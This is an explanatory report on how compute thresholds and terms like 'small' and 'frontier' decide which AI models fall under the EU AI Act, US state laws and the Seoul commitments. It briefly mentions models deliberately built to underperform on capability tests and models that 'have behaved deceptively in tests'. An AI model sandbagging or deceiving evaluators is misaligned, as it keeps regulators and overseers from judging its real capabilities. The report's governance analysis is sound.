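# How Model Size Categories Decide Which AI Models Are Regulated

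## Parameters, training compute and why laws sort models by size

Several governments regulate advanced AI by sorting models into categories and attaching legal duties to each. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "general-purpose AI models" and puts heavier duties on a subset "with systemic risk". State laws in the United States apply to "frontier models" and the large companies that develop them. Lawmakers and regulators define these categories mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European thresholds are 10^23 and 10^25 operations, and the American threshold is 10^26.

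Lawmakers worry that a finished model could help someone write malware or design a pathogen, for example, or fail in a way that affects the millions of people who rely on it. These abilities and failures are hard to measure, and nobody can measure them before the model exists. Laws therefore use compute, which can be measured, as a proxy for them.

### How developers train and run a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers often put the count in the model's name, so "7B" means seven billion parameters. The arrangement of the parameters is the model's architecture. Training usually starts with roughly random parameters. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each next token. The training program compares the prediction with the real token and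 shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over trillions of tokens is called pre-training, and it has traditionally used most of the training compute.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, for example to make it follow instructions or write better code. One company can fine-tune a model that another company built. Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger model. This passes on some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

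Inference, which means running the finished model to answer a request, takes very little computation per answer compared with training. But according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, the total for a model with hundreds of millions of users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude.

### Counting the operations

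The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A FLOP count is a total, like the distance a car has driven. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

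A developer can therefore work out training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the top speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. It can also work from the model itself, with a well-known approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The approximation comes from the research literature, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer it to developers as one way to estimate their training compute. It suits "dense" models,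 which use every parameter to process every token. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, need a different count.

Take a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63 times the lower European threshold and a little under two-thirds of the upper one. It would take about 33,000 A100s a week at top speed. Real training runs are slower, and the Commission assumes half of top speed in its worked examples, which would double the time.

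### Why regulators look at size at all

Laws sort models by size mainly because researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers add compute, along with parameters and data to match. Lower error tends to bring better performance on practical tasks, though less smoothly. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. This may not matter much to a regulator, since a nearly right answer is often useless and the useful ability still arrives suddenly.

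Training compute predicts a model's ability only roughly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test. With the developer and release period held fixed, ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. But compute accounted for only 32 percent of the variation in scores across the whole sample. The rest came from differences between developers, shared technical progress and, most of all, peculiarities of individual models.

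At the top of the range, compute mattered far more, explaining 80 to 90 percent of performance. That figure deserves some caution because it rests on the best-scoring model in each of two periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and the researchers used outside estimates of compute for large proprietary models. Scale remained the largest factor at the frontier when they dropped those estimates. They also left out "reasoning" models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering, so the result may not apply to them. This evidence suggests that a compute threshold can identify the very largest models reasonably well but is a poor way to rank models of similar size.

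There are also practical reasons to use training compute. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate the compute in advance. This lets a regulator ask for precautions before training starts. The expense also keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million and those for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, using an optimistic rental rate and counting only the final run. University groups and most startups do not spend that much on one model.

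The final training run is only a small part of what a leading developer spends, however. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest went to finding out what works. A competitor who learns this from the leaders could get a similar result for much less money, which weakens the assumption that only rich companies can build models of a given ability.

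Ownership of computing power is also concentrated. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records that nearly all the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners. So for some of the most important developers, a second company knows roughly how much computing took place and could, in principle, confirm the figure to a regulator without seeing the model or its training data.

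### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, used these points to make a detailed case for compute thresholds. Other researchers had already suggested such thresholds, and the AI Act and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, already used them, but little had been written about them. Heim and Koessler were partly answering a paper by Sara Hooker, who had questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds would soon become obsolete. They conceded much of this. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well a society can cope with attacks and accidents. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy for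 risk".

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a way to identify which models need closer examination. They argue that the easier a metric is to check, the less closely it tends to track risk, so regulators should attach stricter duties only to better metrics. Developers whose models cross a compute threshold should have to take inexpensive, reversible steps, namely notifying the authorities, testing the model and assessing its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards they must keep in place. Some precautions, such as strong security against theft of the model, can start at the threshold, provided that developers may relax them if tests show they are unnecessary. Heim and Koessler compare this approach with ecological risk assessment in the United States, where regulators first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carry out a full study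 only if it does.

They also limit the filter to large-scale harms from general-purpose models. Copyright and privacy problems arise at any size. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model and has little to do with the model's training compute.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, reached much the same position a year later. It advised against using training compute alone and suggested that, if lawmakers used it at all, it might work best as an inexpensive initial screen. The weak point of this arrangement is the second stage, testing what models can do. Heim and Koessler admit that capability tests are immature, that small changes in wording can swing the results, and that a company could design a model to do badly on them. If regulators cannot trust the tests, the compute threshold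 will play a larger part in deciding which models are regulated than its defenders intended.

### Why parameter count gave way to compute

The European Commission's 2025 test for general-purpose models uses training compute, although parameter count looks like the more natural measure of size. Parameter count is easy to check, developers often publish it, and the AI Act itself refers to it. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles) describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. The Commission based its test of that description on compute because a single compute figure combines the number of parameters with the amount of data.

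A model with fewer parameters can take more computation to train, as two unnamed models in the Commission's examples show. One has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the second model is above the 10^23 threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model in the calculation above would also pass 10^25 FLOP if its developer doubled the training data and kept the number of parameters the same.

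A model's design also affects how well its parameter count tracks its capability. A mixture-of-experts architecture can greatly increase the count without a matching rise in capability, while pruning, which deletes parameters that contribute little, can lower the count without much loss. Developers could therefore avoid a legal threshold based on parameters fairly easily. Heim and Koessler compared the candidate metrics in a first-pass ranking, part of which follows. The grades are their judgments, not measurements.

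| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

The "high" rating for difficulty of circumvention holds only while training methods stay the same. A developer who only cuts compute gets a weaker model, but better methods can achieve the same performance with less compute. Mertens and colleagues found that matching the test performance of late 2024 would have taken 7.5 times more compute in early 2023. Compute also reflects the amount of data but not its quality.

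### Three kinds of fuzziness

People who call these legal categories fuzzy may mean any of three problems. One way to tell the problems apart is to ask what would happen to each if everyone knew everything about a given model.

People can disagree about whether a vague term applies even when they have all the facts. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". Two officials with the same complete test results could still disagree about whether eleven tasks are a wide range.

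A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is exact, but regulators have only developers' estimates to compare with it. The Commission accepts a 30 percent margin of error, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25 and be over the threshold. There is also no agreed standard for what to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the AI Act also counts later work such as fine-tuning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that none has an independent technical means of checking the figures companies report. Regulators could use what cloud providers know to check them, but have not yet built a system for doing so.

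A precise measure of a model's size can still be a poor measure of its risk. Researchers set MegaSyn, a specialized drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including some known chemical agents. Such a tool needs far less compute than a frontier language model. The mismatch can also arise after training, because fine-tuning and better prompting can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, while using little compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the threshold regimes it surveys attaches a duty to inference.

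Official guidance can narrow the meaning of a vague word, and audits or reports from cloud providers can help verify a doubtful figure. If a metric doesn't match what the law is meant to cover, regulators can choose a different one or add a second test after the first. Fixing one problem can also create another. The Commission's 10^23 threshold gave developers a number to check, so they didn't have to argue about how many tasks make a wide range. But some models above the threshold can do only one thing, such as transcribe speech, and a model below it might be broadly capable. The Commission therefore allowed exceptions in both directions, based on whether the model shows "significant generality".

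## What "small", "large" and "frontier" mean in research, company and standards documents

Researchers and companies also describe models as "small", "large" or "frontier", but they use all three words inconsistently. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B can be large, small or neither, depending on the paper. *NLD-LLM* (2025), a comparison of models on description tasks, counts it as large, while *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) tests it as a small model. It is too big for *Small Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey that stops at five billion parameters. It is also well below the tens or hundreds of billions of parameters in the models that *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) uses to illustrate the original meaning of "large language model".

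### Where researchers draw the line for "small"

Because there is no accepted cutoff between small and large models, *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) calls a model small only in relation to a larger one, so a 7B model is small beside a 70B model and large beside a 1B model. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) still found no universal threshold.

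Most researchers give a size range, chosen to suit the hardware or experiment they have in mind. Lu and colleagues focused on phones, tablets and smartwatches. *Less Is More* (2026) describes putting a model inside a mobile game. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, is about agents, which are programs that use a model to call other software and carry out tasks in several steps. Sharma and Mehta's *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) is also about agents. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, considers what a high-end laptop or workstation can run. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) use "small-scale" for models below the range that most of the other papers cover.

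| Source | Year | Parameters of a "small" model |
|---|---|---|
| *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* | 2026 | 1 to 30 million |
| *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* | 2026 | 70 to 410 million gives "broad coverage" |
| *Less Is More* | 2026 | Typically under 3 billion |
| Lu and colleagues | 2024 | 100 million to 5 billion |
| *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* | 2025 | Most models under 10 billion |
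| Sharma and Mehta | 2025 | 1 to 12 billion, occasionally about 20 billion |
| *MÖVE* | 2026 | Under about 20 billion |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 2025 | A few hundred million to about 30 billion |

The upper limits differ by a factor of a thousand, and they do not move steadily in either direction over the years.

Some researchers have tried to separate small models from large ones by ability instead. *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (2024) reports that people typically call a model large if it shows emergent abilities, which smaller models lack. But the survey uses emergent abilities to set the minimum size of a small model. Its definition covers models from the size where these abilities appear for a specialized task up to the largest size that the available resources can handle.

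Abilities also now appear in smaller models than before. Researchers used to think that multi-step reasoning required about 100 billion parameters, but Srivastava and colleagues point out that Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion, performs about as well as GPT-3.5. Models of the same size can also perform very differently. On a test of school mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B scored about 92 percent and Mistral 7B about 55 percent, a gap that Srivastava and colleagues attribute mainly to training data and methods.

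### Small enough for a phone

The NVIDIA paper proposes defining a small language model as one that "can fit onto a common consumer electronic device" and answer a single user's requests quickly enough to be practical. Every other language model is large. An appendix explains that a definition based on parameters or FLOP would soon be out of date, because "what qualifies as 'small' today may be 'large' tomorrow". The figure of 10 billion parameters in the table is only the paper's estimate for 2025.

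A device definition depends on how much memory a model needs, which is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly use two bytes, or 16 bits. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, calculate that a 3B model stored this way takes six to seven gigabytes, which leaves a little room on a phone with eight, such as the iPhone 17. A 4B model would fill the phone's memory. They therefore set a limit of about three billion parameters, and call the models below it "tiny" because other researchers had already used "small" for so many different ranges.

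This limit assumes that each parameter takes two bytes, but developers can quantize a model, which means storing each parameter less precisely. Sood and Savelka report that Llama 3.1 8B takes 16.1 gigabytes at 16 bits and 8.0 at eight bits. At four bits it would take about four gigabytes and fit on the phone with all eight billion parameters. Srivastava and colleagues count a larger model as small if compression makes it about as efficient as a small model. The limit is also higher on newer phones such as the iPhone 17 Pro, which has 12 gigabytes of memory.

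A device-based definition helps someone choose a model for an app, but it would work badly in a law because a model's category would depend on which phones were on sale and how each user had stored the file.

These definitions also concern the cost of running a model, while the legal thresholds concern the cost of training it. Lu and colleagues observe that developers often train small models on more data than scaling laws recommend, because the result performs better once people are using it. Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens. If the 1.5B version saw all of them, the approximation C ≈ 6ND gives:

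6 × (1.5 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

A model with 1.5 billion parameters falls within six of the eight ranges in the table, but its training compute would exceed the European Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models.

### What the size in a model's name refers to

Companies use size words in product names. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in Small, Medium, Large and XL versions. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives their sizes as 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so the XL version would now count as small under most of the ranges above. Microsoft's Phi-3 family includes a "mini" with 3.8 billion parameters and a "small" with seven billion.

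Many commercial tiers, including OpenAI's "mini" and "nano" models and Google's "Flash" and "Flash-Lite" models, usually come without a published parameter count. The names indicate only that a model is cheaper or faster than others in the same family. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) notes that parameter counts for current frontier models are mostly undisclosed too. *MÖVE* relies on estimates for some of the sizes in its table.

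Even when a model's size is published, papers can report it incorrectly. *NLD-LLM* lists Phi-4-mini at 1.3 billion parameters and counts it among its small models, which generally have under two billion. *Less Is More* and Sharma and Mehta both give 3.8 billion, which would put it well over that limit.

A correct parameter count can still be ambiguous. DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, called active parameters, for any one token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, while the active count determines how much computation each token takes. Using the total in C ≈ 6ND would overstate the training compute about eighteenfold. DeepSeek also used R1 to train "R1-Distill" models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Anyone running "DeepSeek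 R1" on a laptop is almost certainly running one of these.

Some model names give an "effective" size. Google's Gemma 3n E2B contains roughly five billion parameters, but "E2B" stands for two billion effective ones, because software can keep the rest out of the processor's fast memory. This figure describes memory use on a device, so it is not comparable with DeepSeek's active parameter count.

Researchers also disagree about which parameters to include. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) leaves out the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. By this count, the paper's smallest model has 13 million parameters. Its dimensions imply a list of about 512 numbers for each of 65,536 tokens, so the omitted table holds about 34 million parameters, more than the rest of the model. The table would add only about one percent to the paper's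 largest model, which has 52 billion parameters.

Rounding adds a further error. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) found that developers use "1B" for models with up to nearly two billion parameters, such as Olmo 2 1B, which has 1.5 billion. A rule that refers to a number of parameters, such as the one billion in the AI Act's recital, needs to specify which parameters count.

### Three definitions of "frontier"

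In everyday research, "frontier" often means the leading commercial models. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), for example, applies it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Policy writers try to be more exact, but Ravindran and colleagues found no agreed definition in policy documents. Some documents define frontier models by comparison with competing models, while others define them by their dangers or training compute. Some critics reject the word as hype that draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

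*What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo from the American think tank Third Way, argues that policymakers should worry less about which definition is technically correct and more about designing a policy that covers the most concerning capabilities. This is sensible advice, but any such policy still has to say which models it covers. Three well-known definitions, all based on a comparison with other models, would cover different models.

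The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit funded by fees from its members, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum wrote this definition for membership purposes and made it broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a member must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy such models at scale.

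Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent auditors to check the safety and security claims of leading developers. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of general capability benchmarks. A system here is a model plus the software around it, such as the tools it can use. They chose capabilities over compute or spending because capabilities relate more directly to risk.

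The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, are voluntary promises that sixteen companies made to the British and South Korean governments. They cover highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", with no grace period.

### How an ageing model fares

Suppose a company releases Model A, and on that day it is the best general-purpose model on every test. All three definitions count it as a frontier model. Some months later, a competitor releases Model B, which beats Model A on every test. Whether Model A is still a frontier model 18 months after its release depends on when and how Model B was released.

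| Release of Model B | Frontier Model Forum | Auditing paper | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone, when A is 4 months old | Not frontier | Not frontier | Not frontier |
| To everyone, when A is 8 months old | Frontier | Frontier | Not frontier |
| To selected customers when A is 4 months old, to everyone 4 months later | Frontier | Not frontier, if B sets the state of the art from its limited release | Not frontier |

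On a strict reading of the Seoul text, Model A loses its status as soon as Model B appears. Under the other two definitions, it keeps the status for about another year. Model A's age has no direct effect under any of the three. The Forum's definition and the auditing paper's differ in the third case because the Forum counts from wide deployment, while the paper refers only to the state of the art. Brundage and colleagues do not say whether a model that few people can use sets the state of the art.

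The two definitions can also give different results if Model B is better overall but Model A leads on a test of a high-risk capability, such as hacking. The Forum accepts such tests as a basis for comparison, so it could still treat Model A as frontier, while the auditing definition uses only general benchmarks. A company could also give Model A better tools and bring the whole system back within a year of the state of the art. The system would then count as frontier under the auditing definition but not under the Forum's, which covers only models.

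The Seoul wording also leaves some room for argument. It refers to "the most advanced models" without saying how many there are, so a company in second place could claim that its model is included or that it isn't. The British government had used nearly the same words in a 2023 paper, which compared frontier AI with "today's most advanced models". A note by the law firm Wiggin, *UK Department of Science, Innovation & Technology publishes papers on frontier AI* (2023), lists that paper's examples as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. If "today" always meant 2023, Phi-3.5-mini might be a frontier model, since it performs about as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The Seoul text omits "today's", which makes it clearer that the standard for comparison changes as models improve.

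Brundage and colleagues warn that a definition with a one-year window would cover very few systems if benchmark progress slowed, and many if it were rapid. The threshold is in effect the previous year's best score. When progress is slow, that score is close to the current best, so only the leaders exceed it. This assumes that other companies stay behind. If they caught up during a slowdown, many companies could exceed the threshold together.

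The strictness of the Seoul definition matters because the commitments apply only to frontier models and systems. A signatory whose best model trails the leaders could argue that it has promised nothing about that model. Some companies have not made this argument. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and twelve had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). One of the twelve was Cohere, a Canadian developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses outside estimates to place Cohere's models below the American compute line for a frontier model. But a company can also announce that a new release is not frontier.

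### Range of tasks and rank among models

The older terms "foundation model" and "general-purpose" describe properties other than size. Researchers at Stanford introduced "foundation model" in 2021 for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, so the term describes how people build and use a model. "General-purpose" describes the range of things a model can do. Schwab and colleagues trace its use as a regulatory concept to the AI Act.

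According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), "frontier" moved from research into policy in 2023, when policymakers and AI companies wanted a word for the few general-purpose models so new that their risks were hard to predict. Markus Anderljung and co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation* in July of that year, and the Frontier Model Forum launched 20 days later. *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that might be dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. This definition doesn't depend on rank, so a dangerous model would remain frontier after its rivals overtook it, and even the best model might not be frontier if it were harmless.

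Documents use the newer words alongside the older ones. American state laws, for instance, define a frontier model as a particular kind of foundation model. But generality and frontier status are easy to confuse, because the best-known models have both. A chess program may be the strongest in the world and still be narrow AI, a contrast the British government drew in its 2023 paper. An unchanged chatbot from 2023 that can translate, summarize and write code is as general as it ever was, but it has lost its frontier status because newer models are far more capable.

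Governments have not always required both properties. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley declaration at a summit in England. According to Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, its description of frontier AI covered general-purpose models "as well as relevant specific narrow AI" with potentially harmful capabilities. The Seoul commitments, made six months later, mention only general-purpose models and systems. A specialized biology model could fall under the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul commitments. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their definition, since a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field and score poorly on general benchmarks. They suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could cover such systems.

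Rank also changes for reasons that have little to do with danger. A model that can help someone design a pathogen can still do so after a better model comes out, but under a definition by rank, the duties attached to it would lapse. A fixed compute threshold has the opposite fault, because it still covers models of a given size after they become commonplace.

### What standards define and leave open

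Technical standards do little to settle these questions. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for all kinds of AI systems. The international standard ISO/IEC 23894 gives similarly general advice on managing AI risk, and neither document sorts models by size or by distance from the frontier. NIST's 2024 supplement to the framework covers generative AI, a category based on what a model produces. European standards bodies have worked mainly on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a category based largely on what a system is used for. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a separate, voluntary code of practice.

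The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), by Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts the NIST and ISO/IEC guidance for developers of the most advanced models. It usually refers to general-purpose, foundation, generative and frontier models as "GPAI/foundation models", and distinguishes between them only where it needs to. An earlier version mostly used "general purpose AI systems". The researchers changed the term to make clear that the guidance was mainly for companies that build the underlying models, rather than those that build applications on them.

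The profile can use such a broad term because it asks developers to examine each model individually, identify how people might misuse it, consider whether it could cause severe or catastrophic harm, and set limits on the risk they will accept. A company following voluntary guidance can decide for itself how much of this work a modest model needs. The definition matters much more for a legal duty, because a regulator and a company may disagree about whether the duty applies at all.

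Many governments have nevertheless left general-purpose AI undefined in their binding rules. Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, counting the European Union as one, and found that three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define the term. Most of the definitions were in non-binding guidance and strategy documents.

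## The European Union's two categories: general-purpose models and models with systemic risk

The European Union defines general-purpose AI models in binding law, but the numerical threshold that companies check first is in non-binding guidance. The AI Act divides these models into two tiers. Every provider, meaning a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name, has documentation and copyright duties. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also assess and reduce its dangers.

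The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems by their intended purpose and contained neither tier. ChatGPT and similar tools fitted that plan badly because people could use them for almost anything. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues describe the negotiations that followed in Aspen Digital's collection of AI definitions. The European Parliament wanted disclosure duties for all foundation models. The Council, which represents national governments, preferred a code of conduct because it feared that regulation would hold back young European companies. The Commission suggested heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final law also has tiers.

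### A definition without a number

A general-purpose model, under Article 3(63), must display significant generality, competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be able to form part of many different products. The definition applies whether the company sells the model, gives it away or offers it only through a website. The article excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, an exclusion that became contentious in 2026.

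Recital 98, which mentions a billion parameters, does not say how much data counts as a "large amount". The Commission had to turn this into something companies could check. It decided that it could not list every task a general-purpose model must be able to do, so in its guidelines of July 2025 the European Commission set two conditions instead:

- The model's training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP.
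- The model can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

Language includes speech and computer code. The Commission singled it out because a model that produces language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission also included image and video generators, though it acknowledged that they typically have a narrower range of uses.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

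### Models that meet the criterion and are not general-purpose

The Commission calls its test an "indicative criterion" because it allows exceptions in both directions. The guidelines work through a series of invented models, including these:

| What the model does | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
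| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Turns text into speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Increases the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Generates music with lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Models weather patterns | 10^24 | No | No |
| Generates text, but cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |

The answers in the last column assume that the narrow models really can do only a narrow set of tasks. Where the criterion conflicts with the wording of Article 3(63), the wording takes precedence.

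The guidelines allow for a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP to be general-purpose, but none of the examples shows one. A company with an efficient, broadly capable model just under that threshold therefore has little guidance on whether the model counts as general-purpose.

The Commission also never explains the word "competently," as Lenhart and colleagues point out. They question the assumption that only competent models need regulating, since incompetence is often a reason to regulate people. The guidelines come closest to a standard in an example about sound effects, in which a model can produce speech that does not stay consistent over a brief conversation. The Commission treats that model as narrow if it can do nothing else well.

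To decide whether a model is narrow, someone must also know what it can do when it reaches the market. Lenhart and colleagues doubt this will always be clear. A company might test its model too little, perhaps to avoid regulation, and some models have behaved deceptively in tests.

### Why the threshold rose tenfold

The Commission's draft of April 2025 set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. Under the approximation C ≈ 6ND, a model with one billion parameters would reach that threshold after about 1.7 trillion training tokens, and the final threshold of 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion.

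The Commission explains the change in a footnote to the final guidelines. Its earlier set of reference models with roughly a billion parameters included several that took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. It decided these were unrepresentative because academic groups and other non-commercial organizations had trained them purely for research. Only one of the eight models in the final set, the 3.8-billion-parameter model described earlier, is below the new threshold. The most compute-intensive model in the set took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

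This reasoning is open to question, because the Act's definition depends on what a model can do, not who trained it. A research group's model could be as general as a company's. The choice makes more sense as a way to keep paperwork away from groups legislators were less worried about.

The Commission also weakened the legal effect of the compute threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, reports that under the draft, a model with enough compute and the ability to generate text or images was presumed to be general-purpose unless the company proved otherwise. The final text mentions no presumption for this tier. In practice, a company with a language model well above 10^23 FLOP would probably still have to explain why the Commission should regard the model as narrow.

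Even the higher threshold covers many models. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack, a technology news site. These figures are only a rough guide to how many models the Act covers, because some of the models may be narrow or unavailable in the EU, and developers have released many more since.

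### A "small" model above the line

Suppose a company trains a model with three billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, the amount of data behind Qwen2.5:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The company could reasonably sell this as a small model, but its training compute is more than three times the Commission's criterion, which it met after only 5.6 trillion tokens. Under the April draft, it would have met the criterion after 560 billion. If the model can write, translate, summarize and answer questions reasonably well, the company has the same basic duties as the developer of a model twenty times the size.

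But the model is far below the systemic-risk tier. To reach 10^25 FLOP with three billion parameters, the company would need to train on about 560 trillion tokens, roughly 31 times as many as it used.

A provider usually can't avoid the rules by releasing a cut-down version of a larger model. The Commission counts everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, including versions the provider later fine-tunes or compresses. Other companies that modify the model generally take on duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

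### Two routes into the systemic-risk tier

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Like the Seoul commitments, which use almost the same wording, this definition compares a model with other models. The Commission accepts that the standard will rise as models improve.

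Article 51 makes this comparison easier to apply by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is fixed while the standard it stands in for changes, so a model stays above the threshold even after newer models overtake it.

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can also match the best models, and it legally belongs to the systemic-risk tier from the moment it does. But under the guidelines, unless the Commission adopts additional benchmarks, only training compute triggers the duty to notify, apart from a rule for modified models. The provider of an unusually efficient model might therefore never notify the Commission, which would have to find the model and designate it.

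The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the Act's enforcement. Annex XIII lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, which the Commission may also judge from the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
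- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
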